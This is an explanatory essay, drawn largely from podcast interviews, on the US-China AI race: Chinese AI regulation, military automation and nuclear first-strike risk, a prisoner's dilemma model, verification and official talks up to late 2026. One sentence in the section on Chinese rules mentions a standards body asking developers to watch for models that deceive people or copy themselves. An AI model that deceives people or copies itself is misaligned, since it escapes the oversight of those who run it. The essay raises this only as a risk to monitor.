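The distribution of compute is better evidence of whether China is racing. A state racing to AGI would probably take scarce chips from some companies and give them to one or two labs. It would also spend enough to hurt other priorities. Sihao Huang suggested comparing what China spends on AI with what it spends on missiles and aircraft carriers, though he doubted its leaders would reveal how they ranked them. VandeHei reports that Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the US on a fraction of the investment, which doesn't look like a crash programme.

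China's official targets also suggest that it isn't racing to build AGI, since they mostly concern using AI. In September 2026, for example, the industry ministry issued a plan to build AI into the software industry, with goals for 2028, according to People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). In March 2026, Premier Li praised China's open-source models and promised to support them, whereas a government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power would probably stop companies from giving away their best models. Beijing is also rationing H200 imports, though China's leaders would presumably want every chip they could get if they expected AGI within a few years.

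None of this rules out a slower AGI programme. If Hannas and Chang are right about the alternative routes, the state could be serious about AGI without building a giant cluster for language models. The signs would then be in research institutes' budgets and in robotics, where a project may serve both AGI and the wide use of AI, and outsiders can't easily tell which one the money is for. For now, the public evidence looks most like a policy of wide use, with AGI research as a long-term bet. That would change if Beijing began to merge labs, restrict the release of models, or set deadlines for model capabilities.

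### Chinese rules on AI

Some people expect Beijing's wish for control to slow Chinese AI down. Sihao Huang agreed in 2024 that China regulated AI more than the US did, but he warned against making too much of it. The rules with real force came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet. It had issued three sets:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms let the regulator supervise how apps choose what people see. The Communist Party had already clashed with ByteDance over Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picked a different set of stories for each reader. These rules also respond to complaints about how delivery apps treat their workers.
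- The 2022 rules on deepfakes require watermarks and make users register under their real identity. If someone asks for a forbidden picture of Xi, the service can record the request against that person's national ID number.
- The 2023 rules on generative AI require models to respect socialist values. Systems that could influence public opinion have to go through a safety review.

Information control is the top priority in China's AI regulation, and enforcement depends a good deal on politics. The generative AI rules require training data to be accurate and objective, which nobody can really check, so companies tend to get into trouble only after a public incident. The regulator's 2023 draft required companies to retrain a model within 30 days if it produced harmful content, instead of just filtering the output. After industry feedback, the regulator removed some of the strictest requirements.

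The three sets of rules apply only to models that the public can use, so a company could train a much more capable model and keep it in the lab without breaking them. Sihao Huang thought this was deliberate, because Beijing wanted to hold its companies back as little as possible. We therefore can't infer from China's strict censorship of chatbots whether it would delay a dangerous model for safety reasons. But Huang thought the regulator could use the same powers for safety if the government wanted it to. A Chinese standards body had already asked developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, though it couldn't require them to.

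Sihao Huang also expected China to pass a general AI law "at some point", unless it became hesitant about slowing development. Scholars were circulating drafts at the time. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found no sign in March 2026 that such a law was imminent. The legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, in almost the same words as the year before. Lawmakers had instead added AI safety provisions to the existing Cybersecurity Law and, according to the newsletter, would probably continue this piecemeal approach. Huang gave no date, so he may still be right, but so far China seems to have hesitated in the way he said it might.

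The five-year plan calls for managing risks over the whole life of an AI system, which could in principle cover a model before its release. The only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

### The military contest

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the US and China are clearly not in an AI arms race in the academic sense, in which two rivals drive each other to abnormally high defence spending. A Bloomberg estimate from a couple of years earlier put AI at about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. Scharre said senior officials' spending shows that their real priority is the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, although they call AI their top priority.

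The figure is old, though, and covers only the United States. One per cent of a budget of roughly $850 billion is also more than $8 billion a year. The figure shows that AI wasn't driving American defence spending at the time, but not how fast either country was increasing its effort.

Scharre also thought the US military was at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in its use of AI. If so, it hardly matters whether American companies are six or twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, since neither military is using the latest models. The advantage goes to whichever military reorganises itself to use the AI already available, and Scharre didn't know which that would be. China's military might move faster because it feels behind and may test new systems less carefully. But the Chinese officers he had talked to were wary of AI and wanted people to stay in control of it.

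He applied the same reasoning to the economy. The US had a massive advantage in compute and attracted many of the best Chinese researchers. Like Ding, he doubted that China's larger population gave it better data, since Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion users around the world. But he expected the American lead in models to make almost no difference to how societies use AI, because the technology spreads too quickly. Resources that chip export controls don't restrict, such as electricity and industrial robots, then start to matter more. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much electricity generating capacity as the US over five years, and more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

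## The danger of war and the case for agreements with China

A race to build better AI could end in war even if neither government wants one. On The 80,000 Hours Podcast, Sihao Huang described two ways this might happen. Both militaries might adopt fast but unreliable weapons, each because it expects the other to, and those weapons could then start a fight by mistake. Alternatively, a government might launch a nuclear strike because it expects its rival's AI to give the rival permanent dominance.

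### Weapons too fast for people

Sihao Huang gave the example of a weapon that reacts within a second, or even a tenth of a second, while people take minutes. It would sometimes kill its own users or people it wasn't supposed to hit. If China fielded such a weapon, the US might feel it had to field one too, because the slower side could lose the battle.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that this is an arms race in speed. It has already happened on a small scale. Since the 1980s, warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode, because missiles can arrive too quickly for a crew to respond. Patriot air defence batteries, which also have automated functions, hit friendly forces in 2003. Scharre expects machines to make the decisions over a growing area, which may eventually cover a whole front.

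Scharre worries most that such a war could become a "flash war" that escalates faster than commanders can understand it. On stock markets, trading algorithms react to each other in milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes" before anyone could step in. Exchanges now suspend trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can suspend the fighting between two armies at war.

Scharre thinks people are better at following the vague orders that keep a crisis under control. An officer can understand an order to defend the ship without starting a war, for example. Scharre also described Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, not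 launches.

Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that a modern language model might have reasoned the same way. Scharre agreed, but said nobody could find out how reliably it would do so. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no data on surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a model with. He would rather use AI to make the case that an alarm is false, so that officers have a list of things to check.

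Scharre didn't expect machine-speed war for another 30 or 40 years, except in cyberspace, where he thought it would come much sooner. His forecast depends mainly on how slowly armed forces change, so rapid progress in AI models doesn't refute it.

AI could also cause a war by making military strength harder to judge. A government can count its rival's tanks, but it can't easily tell whose drone software is better, so both sides may think they would win. But better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US saw the preparations and warned its allies. Scharre didn't know which effect would be larger.

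### Would a losing state strike first?

In Sihao Huang's nuclear scenario, it is 2040 and the US has an AI that roughly matches human ability in almost every field. The system is about to start doing AI research, with enough compute to run on a vast scale. A Chinese leader might conclude that this would "forever make America dominant in human history" and decide to risk a nuclear attack before that happens.

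Sihao Huang called this a very particular case and didn't say how likely it was. He also worried that China might be the one to go ahead without consulting anyone. He wanted the US and China to make the decision together with other countries, including those with no frontier AI of their own, such as Mozambique.

The attack would make sense only if the Chinese leader thought American dominance was worse than American retaliation, which would be devastating. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that governments know what nuclear war looks like but have much less idea what losing a race to AGI would be like. Losing might matter less than the leader fears. The US and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they can't force a nuclear-armed North Korea to give up anything it cares about enough. If China could still retaliate after being attacked,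 American AI might not bring the total dominance that would motivate a Chinese strike.

A lot therefore depends on whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate, known as its second-strike capability. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered three ways to do this: destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, and shooting down the missiles in flight.

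**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. The attacker also has to find every submarine, because a single one may carry up to 200 warheads.

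**Mobile launchers.** China and Russia also put missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, since the US probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. It wouldn't have to locate each truck exactly, because an attacker could use nuclear weapons on the whole area where the truck might be, and AI could make that area much smaller. Nets over roads, decoy trucks and driving faster are fairly simple defences, and Winter-Levy stressed that none of them requires advanced AI.

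A country defending against missiles in flight has less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from the decoys. AI could help with both tasks, but decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the US was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would at best stop missiles from North Korea, but not from Russia.

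Winter-Levy was least certain about command systems, because AI might help attackers break into the networks. But an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed.

These obstacles make a perfect first strike very unlikely, but an attacker might accept an imperfect one. If China had 600 warheads and the US could destroy 90 per cent of them, 60 would remain. Most academics who study deterrence would consider that more than enough to prevent an attack, but US policy has long assumed that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy and Lalwani said this disagreement is about politics, and that better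 technology won't settle it.

They still feared periods of vulnerability, when one country's AI improves faster than another can protect its weapons. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. A rival could see a new network of undersea sensors and respond to it, but China might not notice if an AI suddenly got much better at analysing pictures the US already had.

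China might also act on a mistaken suspicion. Scharre thinks China's recent nuclear build-up is partly a reaction to American drones and satellites. Winter-Levy pointed out that many ways of protecting an arsenal, such as driving launchers faster or letting junior officers order a launch, make accidents more likely. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a successful first strike possible.

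### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Sihao Huang compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. Each country can either test a dangerous system before deploying it or rush to deploy it. The first number in each cell is the result for the US and the second is for China. Higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
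| **US rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets 3 by holding back and 5 by rushing. If China rushes, the US gets 0 by holding back and 1 by rushing. Either way, the US does better by rushing. China faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Sihao Huang's remedy was to connect this game to others. Suppose the two countries agree that whoever rushes will lose something worth 3 points in another area, such as trade:

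| | China holds back | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US rushes** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

If China holds back, the US now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by rushing. If China rushes, the US gets 0 by holding back and −2 by rushing. Holding back is the best choice for each country whatever the other does. With these numbers, any penalty above 2 is enough to make it so.

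That assumes the other side always finds out. If the chance of detection were only 50 per cent, the expected penalty would be 1.5, and a country whose rival held back would get 3.5 by rushing, compared with 3 by also holding back. A penalty of 3 deters rushing only if the chance of detection is above two thirds. So an agreement usually needs some form of inspection, or a much larger penalty.

Linking issues is weakest as a remedy in the case Sihao Huang feared most, where rushing could bring permanent dominance. The value of rushing might then be 100 instead of 5, and the penalty would have to exceed 97. Few trade measures could impose a penalty that large, and a country that dominated the world might be able to avoid it anyway. The approach looks more promising for autonomous weapons, where cheating brings a smaller advantage and the two governments will have to deal with each other again.

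### Three ways out of a race

Sihao Huang named three ways to avoid a race. A country can get so far ahead that its rival can't compete, which was his reason for supporting the chip controls. The rivals can coordinate, enforcing their agreements through inspections and by linking them to other issues. Or the likely winner can convince the other side that losing won't be so bad, for instance by committing to share the economic gains.

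Dominance could easily undermine coordination and promises to share. In the nuclear scenario, a country sees its rival pulling permanently ahead, so a bigger American lead could make that scenario more likely. The controls also make a promise to share AI harder to believe. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and Chinese diplomats at the UN accused an unnamed developed country of forming small clubs to preserve its hegemony. Sihao Huang took the accusation as a reference to the controls. He thought China was using the argument for its own ends but agreed that access to AI matters.

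He replied that the US can pursue both dominance and coordination, using its lead to reach agreement with China on the risks and on commitments that would hold if the gap closed. Jake Sullivan took a similar position in the interview carried on the podcast's feed. According to 80,000 Hours, he wanted the two countries to "compete like hell" with enough guardrails to prevent conflict, and he didn't think any "grand bargain" could end the competition.

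The events of 2026 support part of this reply. The US filed its rule against renting chips abroad two days before a summit in China at which AI was on the agenda, so controls and talks can at least coexist. But a government that values its lead may not want to limit itself. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed with Xi in September on an AI alert system but was wary of further safeguards that might make the US lose its lead. Sihao Huang expected a lead to give the US room to be cautious, but Trump treated it as a reason to avoid restrictions.

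China has also nearly caught up on some measures, and Sihao Huang wanted commitments for that situation. Those commitments would have been easier to negotiate while the US had more to offer.

The promise to share benefits is the least developed of the three. When Rodriguez asked for a concrete example, Sihao Huang suggested helping developing countries get access to AI and build their own expertise. This might improve America's reputation, but it offers little to China and wouldn't bind a later president.

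### What the two sides could check

Sihao Huang wanted each country to be able to check whether the other was training models above an agreed size or with particular abilities, and he referred listeners to Lennart Heim's episode. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he would like a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 AI chips. Cloud companies generally can't see what their customers compute, but they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and Heim thought this information would already be very useful. His most ambitious idea was a "compute bank", a group of data centres run by an international agency, modelled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank.

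A registry would work only while dangerous models need thousands of chips. It would also need honest records of where the chips are, and smuggling makes those hard to keep.

Weapons are harder to inspect than data centres. Anyone with a satellite can count missile silos, Scharre said, but whether a person has to approve a launch depends on software and procedures. No country will let a rival study its nuclear command system, because the rival would learn how to attack it. Scharre had no solution, but he said some agreements don't need inspection. The US gave up biological weapons because they could easily harm its own people, and it would stick to that even if others cheated. He thinks the same applies to letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch.

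Automating a nuclear launch is a bad choice whatever the other side does, so in terms of the table, such a promise isn't a prisoner's dilemma. That may be why it was the first important agreement on AI between the two countries, made in November 2024 when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre wants Russia, Britain and France to join, and all five to explain what the promise means in practice.

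### Unofficial talks and a Chinese safety institute

Sihao Huang's most immediate proposal was for China to set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in the US, Britain, Canada and Japan, which test models and compare methods. He had met several Chinese agencies that each claimed to be in charge of AI, though foreigners often assume the government acts as one. The internet regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry had overlapping powers, and the state planning commission had joined them. A single body would give foreign institutes one agency to contact.

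He got part of what he wanted in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It gives foreign experts a Chinese partner, but it isn't a regulator and can't decide what the ministries do. The Western model has also changed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, also in February, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

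Sihao Huang also argued for track two dialogues, talks between scholars, retired officials and others who don't represent their governments. He was helping to run one but couldn't say much about it. He thought they could be unusually influential in China, because the government had few experts on AI risk and the scholars drafting its proposed AI law were reading American and British policy documents and meeting foreign researchers. Former officials can also work out the details of a proposal before governments take it up.

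He gave two examples. The Brookings Institution had held regular meetings with Chinese experts for four or five years and made progress on defining military AI systems. The Safe AI Forum brought together researchers from China, Britain and the US, who called in 2023 for AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

These are modest results. People who attend such meetings can't commit their governments, and many of them probably worried about AI already. Sihao Huang said he hadn't seen costly signals from China, meaning steps that would slow its AI development for the sake of safety, though he added that there were few from anyone else. He also warned that governments found AI easy to discuss for now because nobody had yet worked out how it affected their core interests. He feared the talks would become hollow if they never got to specific problems.

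### Official talks up to December 2026

When Sihao Huang's episode came out, official contacts seemed to be growing. China's vice minister of science and technology had appeared with the US commerce secretary at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, and the two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But in her 2025 episode, Helen Toner said the two governments were "barely talking".

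Contacts resumed in September 2026. US and Chinese economic officials met in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations.

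Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the name. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese statement says "AI". The American name therefore doesn't mean the talks are limited to systems more capable than people.

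Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details on 10 November, before Trump's trip to Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep those models under human control. This is close to what Sihao Huang wanted a Chinese safety institute to do.

The officials in the AI talks also deal with tariffs, so they are well placed to offer something on trade in return for restraint on AI, as Sihao Huang suggested. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could also halt the AI talks, because they are held alongside trade negotiations.

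Neither government's September statement commits it to hold back a model or a weapon, so the agreement hardly changes the incentives to race. The incident channel is more useful against accidents, because it could help one government find out whether an attack by the other's system was deliberate. But its usefulness depends on details the two sides hadn't published by 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Each government will also have to decide how much to admit, since a warning about its own model reveals that model's weaknesses to a rival.
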